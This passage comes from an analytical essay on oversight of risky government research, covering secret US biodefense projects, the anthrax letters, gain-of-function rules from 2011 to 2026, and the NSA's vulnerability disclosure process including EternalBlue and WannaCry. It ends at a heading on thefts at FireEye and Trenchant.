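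In Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert in 1999 and 2000 from commercially available equipment, to find out whether terrorists or a hostile state could do the same unnoticed. The factory produced only harmless substitutes for anthrax. Enemark still considered its legality questionable at best, because the agency had assembled everything needed to produce a weapon except the dangerous germ. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the factory to the White House. They did not identify any lawyer who had approved it.

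Jefferson was a project of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. In 1997 Russian scientists reported that a genetically modified anthrax strain had defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters. American officials wanted to know whether it would also defeat the different vaccine they were giving their own soldiers. They asked Russia for a sample but never received one. The CIA planned to reproduce the strain but hesitated because it had no specific report that an enemy was trying to turn it into a weapon. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan, and Pentagon lawyers approved it. The CIA's apparent restraint achieved little because another agency in the same government was willing to go ahead.

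Of the three projects, Jefferson is the easiest to defend under the treaty. It involved an existing strain and a vaccine already in use, and the plan called for a gram or less. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), held the day the story appeared, spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that nobody in the US government had yet made the strain and that the Pentagon planned to proceed after further reviews. Enemark later wrote as though the project had produced the strain, but according to the briefing, it had not done so by September 2001.

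Clarke also said that all the work had gone through legal review, consultation between agencies and briefings to Congress. But other officials said nobody had ever briefed Clinton on these programs, despite his intense interest in germ weapons. A CIA spokesman said the agency had informed the congressional oversight committees, while Tucker wrote that Congress had not been told that agencies were exceeding the 1975 limits. Both accounts could be true, because the agency could have described the projects without mentioning that they exceeded those limits. A former senior official in Clinton's White House conceded that someone should have been responsible for reviewing all the projects against the country's treaty promises.

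The United States left all three projects out of its yearly declarations. According to Tucker, the Bush administration seemed to imply that the declarations covered only Defense Department activities. That would excuse the omission of Clear Vision, but Bacchus and Jefferson both belonged to Defense Department agencies. Tucker added that if Iran had done the same work in secret, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty.

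Weeks before the story appeared, the administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have added mandatory declarations and inspections to the treaty. Officials told Miller and colleagues that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. When a reporter asked Clarke whether secrecy had played any part, she answered "Absolutely not", then said that one of the draft's faults was that it would reveal information about US biodefense.

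### The anthrax letters

That autumn somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (Mauroni, 2026). Mauroni, then a Pentagon analyst, recalls that many people suspected al Qaeda and that the FBI had no real ability to trace a germ to its source.

The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had prepared and sent the letters alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no jury heard the evidence. That evidence included a genetic comparison linking the spores to a flask in his care. A National Academies committee reviewed the science and reported in February 2011 that the results were consistent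 with the flask as the source but did not prove it, and that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The committee did not assess the rest of the investigation or decide whether Ivins was guilty.

Even with that doubt, the case is strong evidence of insider risk. The letters contained a strain that biodefense laboratories commonly used, and preparing the spores took skill. In 2004, years before the department named Ivins, Tucker argued that the refined material pointed to someone with experience inside biodefense. He thought trusted insiders were a greater danger than burglars, because a vial is easy to hide and background checks cannot catch everyone.

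If the Justice Department was right, the anthrax letters were sent by a man whose official work was anthrax vaccine research, which hardly anyone would have opposed. Treaty lawyers could not have stopped him, because they review official projects and he would have been acting outside his. The risk of an insider attack grows with the number of people who have access to the germs, and the government greatly increased that number in response to the letters. Federal spending on civilian biodefense was $414 million in 2001, and the administration requested about $7.6 billion for 2005. By June 2004, more than 11,000 people had permission to work with the germs and toxins that most worried the government. The expansion may still have been worthwhile, if its benefits outweigh the added insider risk. That risk is greater if some of those people handle strains that existing vaccines cannot stop.

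### The biodefense center and its compliance review

After the attacks, the new Department of Homeland Security created the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick. Its staff study biological threats and analyze germs used in crimes. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) explains how the center chooses its experiments. Every two years, the center assesses dangerous germs by the harm they could do and by how likely terrorists are to produce and spread them. The first assessment, finished in January 2006, ranked 28 human pathogens. When the ranking reveals a gap in knowledge, the center may commission research to fill it. GAO, the congressional audit office, later reported that the center still based its threat research mainly on these gaps.

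Battelle, which had tested the CIA's replica bomb, carried out the first assessment and in December 2006 won the contract to run the center. Battelle therefore had an interest in the research to fill the gaps it had helped identify.

In August 2005 the department ordered a treaty check on all relevant research before funding. Okutani and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009) both describe how it worked:

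1. The project leader writes a summary, including the threat that justifies the work, and answers 22 questions. Seven of them ask about experiments of special concern, such as making a germ more harmful or resistant to treatment.
2. A compliance office examines the answers for legal and policy problems. Its analysts may object that a lawful project is too risky, or that other countries would misread it.
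3. The office assigns a category. Category 1 projects raise no concern. Category 2 projects might look like a treaty problem, for example because they study how an enemy could produce or disperse a germ. Category 3 includes every experiment of special concern and most work with the most dangerous germs.
4. A group of senior officials, with the department's deputy secretary in the chair, makes the decision. They read about category 1 projects, hear a briefing on category 2, and also hear from the lead scientist or program manager on category 3. All of them must agree, and for category 3 each must sign.
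5. The project leader receives a written decision and must return for another review if the project changes significantly.

If the group cannot agree, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides. Work generally needs approval before it starts, although the group can let an urgent category 1 project begin early. In 2008 this was stricter than practice in several comparable programs.

| Program in 2008 | Who reviewed the work | Reviewers from outside government | Did work have to wait for approval? |
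|---|---|---|---|
| US Homeland Security | Senior officials in the department | None | Generally yes |
| US Defense Department | Each branch, with a central group when needed | None | No |
| UK Ministry of Defence | In-house advisers, when scientists asked | None | No |
| Canadian defense research | A committee that audited the program yearly | Three experts | No |
| Australian defense research | An advisory committee | One senior academic | No |

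The Canadian committee could not hold up a project before it began, but its members were told about every project, including classified ones. They could also speak with research staff away from the laboratory, and they published a yearly report on the unclassified work. The German army had no formal treaty review, but it did no classified biodefense research.

Okutani described the American compliance analysts as totally independent of the scientists they reviewed, but both ultimately reported to the same official. That official ran the department's science directorate, which contained the center, and also oversaw the compliance office and sat on the group that made the decisions. By February 2008 that group had considered hundreds of projects and had never sent a disagreement to the Secretary. The compliance office may have fixed bad projects early, or the group's members may have seldom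 objected. Knowing how many projects the reviewers rejected or changed would help show which explanation is right.

Scientists from outside the department had less power. A National Academies panel examined the method behind the threat ranking but not its findings. Battelle set up a scientific council but did not announce its members' names. The members could raise concerns but had no authority to recommend changes. In 2007 an unpublished presidential directive created an interagency review group.

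The center has since survived a plan to close it. The House of Representatives restored its full $60 million budget in September 2017, according to Tradeline's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center Awarded Full Funding* (2017). Defense Daily's *DHS Awards Battelle $481 Million To Manage Biodefense Center* reports that Battelle won a further contract worth up to $480.6 million over up to ten years. The center's forensic arm still appears to be active, since Infection Control Today (2026) named it as the destination for more than 1,000 samples from a suspected illegal laboratory in Las Vegas. The current status of the compliance review is less clear, because both detailed accounts of it are more than 15 years old and the department may have strengthened or weakened it since.

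### Critics and defenders of threat research

Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, made the case for the center's work. They argued that intelligence about biological weapons is often unclear or late, while advances in biology keep adding to what an enemy might do. A government cannot prepare for everything, so they wanted it to use laboratory data to help separate real hazards from imagined ones. An experiment could also save money by showing that a feared weapon does not work. Okutani gives one example of a practical benefit, in which the center's research exposed a threat to the water supply and officials quietly revised a standard to address it. Safer research might have found the same problem, though.

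*Biodefense crossing the line* (Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel, 2016), a 2004 article that its publisher put online much later, drew attention to a talk by George Korch, the center's deputy director. His slides summarized the planned tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark remarked that the same words would describe an offensive program. Anyone could download the slides until April 2004, but the link later stopped working.

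Tucker objected mainly to making new pathogens that no enemy was known to have. He thought terrorists were far from being able to engineer germs, and that American scientists would probably guess wrong about what an enemy would try, since people tend to assume that others will approach a problem as they would. Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed the department's threat research, had partly answered this objection, saying that the center would not enhance germs for "'what-if' type studies" and might do so only when it had validated information that someone else already had. Jefferson would probably have met that standard. But Parker stated the policy in an interview, and the department could abandon it without telling anyone. By 2007, according to Okutani, the center had spent a little time on enhanced and emerging germs and was developing a strategy for more advanced ones. It is unclear whether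 that involved making any.

Nobody has really answered the objection that defenders may guess wrong about which weapons an enemy has. A laboratory can show that a weapon is possible, but not that an enemy is building it. Okutani recounts that in 1942 American planners wrongly assumed Germany had a germ weapons program and overlooked Japan's, which included dropping plague-infected fleas. The United States spent more than $44 million on its own program during the war. The program's only successful vaccine, against the cattle disease rinderpest, began as a purely defensive project. By 1969 the country had a germ arsenal but few usable medical defenses. This history counts against the claim that good defenses must start with offensive research, although biology has changed a great deal since.

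Tucker also complained that each agency judged its own compliance, so its lawyers might feel pressure to find loopholes. The Homeland Security review partly addressed this complaint by requiring unanimous approval in advance, but the people approving the work still belonged to the department that wanted it done.

The critics' prediction of an arms race has less support. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* found that other governments said little about the 2001 disclosures. Germany and Australia defended the American program at talks in Geneva, and only Iran and China criticized it, mildly. In July 2002 an Indian defense official said that his country had tested some biological and chemical agents to develop protection, and that "no convention stops us from doing that". He may have reached that view without any American example. A secret program started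 in response would be hard to detect, so the quiet reaction is only modest evidence against the prediction.

The critics have the better argument on secrecy. In 2001 James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the three projects "foolish, but not illegal" and said the government should do such research openly. The army's biodefense laboratory had worked openly in the 1980s, when it admitted foreign scientists, published about 100 papers a year and helped Argentina develop a vaccine against a hemorrhagic fever. This let other scientists see what the Americans were doing, although it did not persuade the Soviet Union to give up its vast secret weapons program.

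Defenders of secrecy reply that publishing a country's weaknesses would help its attackers. That is a good reason to withhold technical details but a poor reason to hide a project's existence. Tucker proposed that the United States list every project in its yearly declarations and leave out only the sensitive details. The 2001 disclosures offered a rough test of how much harm such openness would do. When reporters asked Clarke about the damage, she said she did not think the details revealed had "done any harm to the program".

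## Research that makes viruses more transmissible and its review boards

In 2011, two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, caused an international dispute by trying to publish studies on bird flu. Both teams had altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people and does not pass easily between them, but about half of those with confirmed cases have died. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

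Biologists call this *gain-of-function research* because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most research that fits the description is harmless. The dispute is about the small part that could produce a germ capable of starting a pandemic.

### The bird flu papers

Three NIH officials defended the studies in The Washington Post in December 2011: Francis Collins, the director; Anthony Fauci, who ran the agency's infectious disease institute; and Gary Nabel. They argued that nature might produce such a virus anyway, and that health officials who knew which mutations to watch for could spot a dangerous strain early and check that vaccines and drugs worked against it. This defensive argument holds only if nature follows roughly the path the laboratory found and somebody samples enough birds to notice.

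That same month, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. By then the teams had revised their papers, a World Health Organization meeting had favored full publication, and officials had found no practical way to send the details only to people who needed them. Board members also said they had heard new evidence that the findings would help surveillance.

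One board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. Twelve members heard the same speakers and were persuaded, so he may just have lost the argument. But NIH both funded the research and ran the board's office, so it couldn't easily refute the complaint. In July 2014 NIH replaced 11 of the board's 23 members, including some who had been there from the start, and called the change normal turnover.

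In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, voluntarily promised to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They extended the halt to a year, until January 2013, and the US government issued new rules the following month, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Pausing for a year is a real sacrifice in a competitive field. But the scientists had already finished the disputed experiments. They had not said in advance what would make them extend the halt or give up the work, and they decided for themselves when the halt had served its purpose.

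### Two groups of scientists

In the summer of 2014, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government cold room. That July, 18 scientists and policy experts, among them Osterholm and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, founded the Cambridge Working Group. They wrote in a statement that accidents with regulated germs were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories, and that a new, highly transmissible virus might be impossible to control if it escaped. They wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create such viruses until someone had credibly quantified the risks and benefits and compared them with those of safer methods.

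A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied within weeks. Its members, who included Fouchier and Kawaoka, were confident that existing laboratories and rules made the work safe. They added that the benefits of research are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes them hard to weigh against risks. This describes basic science fairly, but it doesn't support any particular experiment, because nobody can show that the benefits exceed the risks without weighing them. The argument is also close to a rationalization, since no result could count against it.

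Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, another founder of the Cambridge group, estimated the risk in 2014. American high-security laboratories had reported about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an infection with a transmissible flu strain would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying these figures gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so at the higher probability the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

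Fouchier objected that their infection rate came from laboratories with weaker precautions. His own staff were vaccinated and worked in sealed cabinets. He had a point, since the rate was based on other pathogens and other laboratories. But his own figures implied a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, which is not believable as a real-world risk, because the chance that he had overlooked some way for people or equipment to fail is far larger than the risk he calculated.

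### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters about the pause to 14 institutions, but it could not confirm which projects ultimately stopped. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the pause affected 21 projects. The head of the funding agency could exempt work judged urgent for public health or national security, and NIH soon exempted several projects.

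During the pause, the advisory board recommended an extra review for research that could produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen, regardless of who funded the work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a narrower version in December 2017 that covered only research it funded. No other department set up a review of this kind.

The rules applied to *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, meaning germs likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent. One of the first projects to go through was a bird flu study that NIH had funded in 2013 and stopped in 2014. The process worked like this:

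1. NIH's reviewers judge the proposal's scientific merit, and its infectious disease institute considers funding it.
2. The institute decides whether the work is "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If it decides not, the special review never happens. If it decides so, the applicant can face the review or remove the risky part.
3. A group of officials and experts from across HHS examines the proposal against eight criteria. These include whether a safer method could answer the same question, whether the laboratory could cope with an accident, and whether the benefits justify the risks.
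4. The group sends NIH a recommendation, which is not binding.
5. NIH decides whether to fund the work, sets the conditions, monitors the laboratory, and reports its decision to the group and to the White House science office.

In this case the group approved the study in 2018, along with a second bird flu project, and NIH let both continue. The public learned of the approvals in February 2019 from a news report in *Science*. HHS has since posted general descriptions of its reviews. In 2023 GAO urged HHS to tell the public what expertise the reviewers had and how they applied the criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

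### Four referrals in seven years

NIH referred only four projects for this review between 2017 and July 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Three went ahead after changes, and NIH did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the review group found no safer way to answer the research question. Over most of the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving germs covered by the government's separate rules on dual-use research. Most of those would not have made a germ more dangerous, so the low number of referrals does not by itself show that NIH referred too few. Some applicants may also have dropped the risky part of their proposals before anyone referred them, and the count would not include those successes.

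Critics had more specific reasons to think the framework covered too little research. HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could read the same proposal and disagree. The framework left out viruses found in nature, surveillance work, and vaccine development. It also covered only highly virulent germs, although Covid had shown that a virus with a low fatality rate can still devastate the world. In 2022 the advisory board drafted a proposal to drop that condition (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). Privately funded work was exempt as well. When Boston University was criticized that year for an experiment on the Covid virus, its officials said the study fell outside the rules because no federal money had paid for it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. In *Strengthen oversight of risky research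 on pathogens*, Pannu, Palmer, Lipsitch, Inglesby and colleagues (2022) called for the government to start again with a new policy.

The best-known disagreement over the boundary concerns an NIH-funded project on bat coronaviruses, begun in 2014. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology combined parts of different viruses and found that the results could infect human cells. Some critics say that the 2014 pause should have covered the project and that HHS should have reviewed it after 2017. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly concluded that neither rule applied. Both readings are defensible, but NIH was funding the project when it chose between them.

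This conflict of interest affected the whole process. The institute's staff had already judged a proposal worth funding by the time they asked whether it needed a special review. Referring it would mean months of delay and perhaps hostile press, while a decision not to refer it left no public record. GAO holds that an overseer should be "structurally distinct and separate" from those it oversees, and the first and last steps of the 2017 process did not meet that standard. NIH's staff understood the science better than almost anyone outside, and any other reviewer would have needed their help. That was a reason to consult them, but it doesn't explain why nobody else checked the proposals they chose not to refer.

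### The rules since 2024

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024. It sent more experiments to special review, though fewer than proposed in a draft that had alarmed many scientists, according to UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

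The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days. In June, NIH said it would end support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with weak oversight, and suspend the rest. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported 40 suspended projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The replacement policy came out in July 2026, almost 11 months late.

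The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) supersedes the 2017 and 2024 rules. It bans federal funding for research that is meant to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a germ more transmissible, helping it overcome a vaccine, and recreating an extinct germ. Research that only might produce such an outcome goes to a single new board, which must confirm that the ban doesn't apply.

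| Rule | Who decides that a project needs scrutiny | Who decides its fate |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Funding agency | Funding agency, through exemptions |
| 2017 framework | Funding agency | Funding agency, after advice from an HHS group |
| 2024 policy | Scientist and institution, then funding agency | Funding agency, after department review for the riskiest work |
| 2025 order | Scientists and funding agency | Suspended or ended by presidential order |
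| 2026 policy | Scientist and institution, then funding agency | Funding agency, after the new board's recommendation, unless banned |

The new board deals with part of the conflict of interest. The government has to publish its members' names and confirm that they have no stake in the work, and the board has to report on its recommendations every year. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work raises no concern. The 2017 process did not let outsiders review work the funder had not flagged. But the scientist who wants the grant now makes the first judgment. The main check on this is a penalty of up to five years without federal life science funding for a false declaration. The penalty may deter careless scientists, but it may also frighten careful ones away from harmless work.

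The ban also leaves officials some discretion. They must judge what counts as serious harm to society, and they are told in a footnote to weigh possible medical benefits against it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for over a decade, as saying that the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the banned categories are so broad that stopping the research in them will hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

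Agencies had 90 days to create the board and 120 to publish guidance, so the new system was due to start in mid-November 2026. Institutions have until January 2027 to form review committees. The 2025 suspension lasts until the board and the guidance are in place. Private laboratories that take no federal money are still only encouraged to follow the rules, and the United States has no general biosafety law with enforceable penalties, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) points out.

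### Whether the benefits appeared

In 2011, NIH's leaders promised that this research would lead to better surveillance and vaccines. For its 2026 report, GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts. Seven agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of how germs infect and spread, although one of the seven called the advances incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

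Defenders and critics disagree partly because they count benefits differently. Defenders count an experiment as useful if it adds to knowledge that vaccine designers later use. One of the eight told GAO that the research had made it possible to grow the Covid virus quickly in cells to test a vaccine. Critics count a benefit only if developers used the result directly, and they find no approved vaccine or drug that came from the bird flu or bat coronavirus experiments. They add that companies design vaccines against germs found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there.

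The defenders' standard is too generous, because almost any study of a virus, including a safe one, adds something to what vaccine designers know. One official report found that some of the knowledge from the dangerous experiments could not have been obtained any other way, which helps the defenders, but unique knowledge is not necessarily useful. Differing definitions also make the benefits hard to count. In 2023 GAO wrote that research of this type had led to flu vaccines, but the 2017 framework expressly excluded work done to develop vaccines, so benefits from that work don't support the case for the experiments that worried the reviewers.

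The 2011 promise looks strongest in surveillance. H5N1 has spread among American dairy cattle, with 41 confirmed human cases linked to dairy herds from 2024 to December 2025. Researchers are examining the virus for genetic changes that might help it spread between people, and the ferret studies identified the kinds of mutation that could matter. But GAO gave no example of an outbreak that officials had caught or stopped because of those findings.

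Both sides apply a different standard of evidence to harms than to benefits. Defenders who accept indirect benefits want proof of an actual accident, and none of the sources GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research. Critics who demand direct benefits rely on accidents that might happen, or on the unproven possibility that Covid began with one. The critics' inconsistency is easier to justify, since nobody should wait for a pandemic before counting the risk of one. Benefits are easier to test, because a funder could write down which vaccine or surveillance decision an experiment is supposed to change before paying for it, then check a few years later whether it did.

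## Security agencies and firms that hold attack tools

Virologists who want to study a more transmissible virus may have to create it, but dangerous software flaws already exist because programmers make mistakes. A program as large as Microsoft Windows contains hundreds, some of which let an outsider take over the machine. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a *zero-day*, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Every customer is at risk until somebody tells the maker.

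An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Defenders write exploits partly because a software maker may ignore a report of a flaw until someone demonstrates the break-in. Companies also hire specialists called *red teams* to attack them with realistic tools and see whether anyone notices. Intelligence agencies and police want exploits to get into the computers of spies, terrorists and criminals. These exploits work only while the flaw stays unfixed, which also leaves the country's own citizens exposed, since they usually run the same software.

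### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computers and also helps protect American ones, so it has reasons both to keep a security flaw secret and to report it. In 2010 the US government set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which to do. ("Equities" are the interests each agency has at stake.) Officials kept the process secret until 2014. Agencies mostly failed to follow it for the first few years, and the NSA reviewed flaws internally instead, according to Zetter in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

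The White House published a revised charter in November 2017. Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and also runs the board's secretariat. Nobody from outside the government has a seat. The process works like this:

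1. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to respond.
3. Agencies that disagree try to reach a consensus. If they can't, the board votes.
4. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council, and in principle as far as the president.
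5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year, or sooner if somebody else starts using it.

The board considers four kinds of interest: defense, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries. On defense, members ask how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely attackers are to learn of the flaw, and whether customers would install a fix. To judge the value of keeping the flaw secret, they ask how useful it is for operations and whether the agency could get the same information another way. The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, but it assigns no weights to the questions. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security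 strategist, told Zetter that even software makers struggle to estimate these risks, because they don't know how many medical devices or banking machines contain their code.

The board doesn't review or vote on flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar arrangement, though agencies must tell the other members how many they have excluded. An agency that wants to avoid a vote therefore has an incentive to buy flaws under such agreements. Sellers want these agreements so that they can sell the same flaw to other customers, which means that more buyers than usual may have the flaws an agency acquires this way.

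The process also has a weak legal basis. A reviewer for the Council on Foreign Relations praised the government for publishing the charter but gave it a failing grade on this point, because the charter is an agreement among agencies and not an executive order. Congress has since written only the reporting requirements into law, so a president can change the rest.

### What the published numbers reveal

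For years officials defended the process by citing the share of flaws disclosed. Defense One (2017) reported that Curtis Dukes, a former senior NSA official, estimated that the agency disclosed more than 80% of the flaws it found, while Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, put the figure closer to 90%. Ledgett (2017), who had been the NSA's deputy director until that April, put it at over 90% in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*. These figures are less reassuring than they sound, because a trivial flaw in an obscure program counts the same as one that opens most of the world's office computers. The flaws most useful to an intelligence agency also tend to be the ones that would do most harm in other hands, so an agency could disclose 90% of the flaws it finds and still keep the most dangerous ones.

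A public count exists for only one year. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new and 10 that the board had previously decided to keep, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The office did not publish the number kept. If the officials' percentages still applied, 29 new disclosures would mean that the board kept roughly three to seven new flaws that year. Healey (2022) described a similar estimate of probably single digits a year.

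Flaws accumulate, though. Zetter cites a RAND study of one set of zero-days, which generally went unfixed for seven years or more. At that rate, keeping three to seven a year would produce a stock of about 20 to 50, plus whatever the agencies hold under the exemptions. That may not amount to the "massive stockpiles" that Joyce denied the government had, but a single flaw can be enough to cause a global incident.

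The ten reversed decisions are mildly encouraging because they show that the yearly review can change an outcome. Outsiders can't tell whether the board became more cautious, learned that someone else was using the flaws, or no longer had a use for them. No one knows how much protection the disclosures provided, either. The law requires the office to report how many disclosed flaws the makers fixed, but the office replied that the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

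In *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, which the White House published with the 2017 charter, Joyce promised annual figures. When Zetter wrote, the government had released only the 2023 count, although Congress had required reports going back to 2018.

### The case for keeping some flaws

Joyce argued that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would keep the flaws they had found secret. He also thought American disclosures would seldom fix the flaws those adversaries were using. Ledgett added that attack tools protect troops and disrupt terrorist plots, so people would die if the United States gave them up. He also said no other country would follow the American example.

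The benefits are probably real, although the public has to take them largely on trust. The claim that adversaries use different flaws is easier to test. *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* reports that Schneier and two colleagues examined more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that other people rediscover 15% to 20% of them within a year. The RAND researchers, using a much smaller set, put the figure below 6%. The two studies addressed slightly different questions, and NSA staff say that neither reflects the unusual flaws they work with.

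Even the lower figure matters if an agency keeps a flaw for long. At a constant 6% a year, the chance that someone else finds it within five years is about 27%, and at 15% it is about 56%. Neither calculation includes the chance that someone steals the flaw from the agency.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows. Former employees told The Washington Post that the agency used it for more than five years, as Goodin summarizes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*. Early versions often crashed the target's computer, so a senior supervisor had to approve each use. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

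The board's main questions did not all point the same way:

| Question | Evidence about EternalBlue | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| How widely do people use the software? | Windows ran on much of the world's office equipment | Disclosure |
| How much harm could an attacker do? | One former employee thought the whole Defense Department would be vulnerable | Disclosure |
| How valuable is the intelligence? | Another former employee called it "unreal" | Keeping it |
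| Could someone else learn of the flaw? | Officials worried that a target might discover the exploit and turn it on the United States | Disclosure |

It isn't publicly known whether the board ever voted on EternalBlue. The NSA may have first decided to keep the flaw before 2014, when the wider process barely functioned. But the process had been running properly for about three years by the time Microsoft fixed the flaw. In that time, either the flaw never reached the board or the board let the NSA keep it. Given how dangerous the flaw was, either outcome is a reason to put little trust in the process.

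In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The first batch exploited flaws in network equipment made by Cisco and others. Healey thought the NSA had probably stayed within the letter of the president's policy by keeping those flaws secret but had "almost certainly violated the president's intent". EFF (2016), a digital rights group, wrote that the agency seems to have lost control of the tools in 2013, and argued that if the NSA had known of the theft, it could hardly have justified staying silent.

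The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about EternalBlue, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports that the attack disrupted at least 34% of the trusts that run the health service in England and that an estimated 19,000 or more appointments were lost.

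Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Ledgett replied that in that case the software industry had built the warhead and careless customers had built the rocket motor. He had a point about the customers, since the fix had been available for two months and the affected health service organizations could have protected themselves with simple steps. Schneier also credited the NSA's warning with preventing a much worse disaster.

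Ledgett also makes a weaker claim, that the attackers would have used other flaws if they hadn't known about these. This version of the counterfactual argument assumes that criminals had something comparable ready. WannaCry spread by itself between computers, which few flaws allow. If equally good flaws had been easy to find, the NSA would have had less reason to keep this one for five years.

Dukes offered a better defense, telling Defense One (2017) that the NSA watches for signs that anyone else is using a flaw it has kept secret, and that when it sees them "that decision immediately flips". This safeguard works only if the agency notices. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group US officials have linked to China had started using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, months before the first Shadow Brokers leak. One of those tools relied on a Windows flaw that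 Microsoft did not fix until March 2017. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after watching the NSA use them. So either the NSA missed this for a year or it did not immediately reverse its decision to keep the flaw secret.

### Thefts at FireEye and Trenchant

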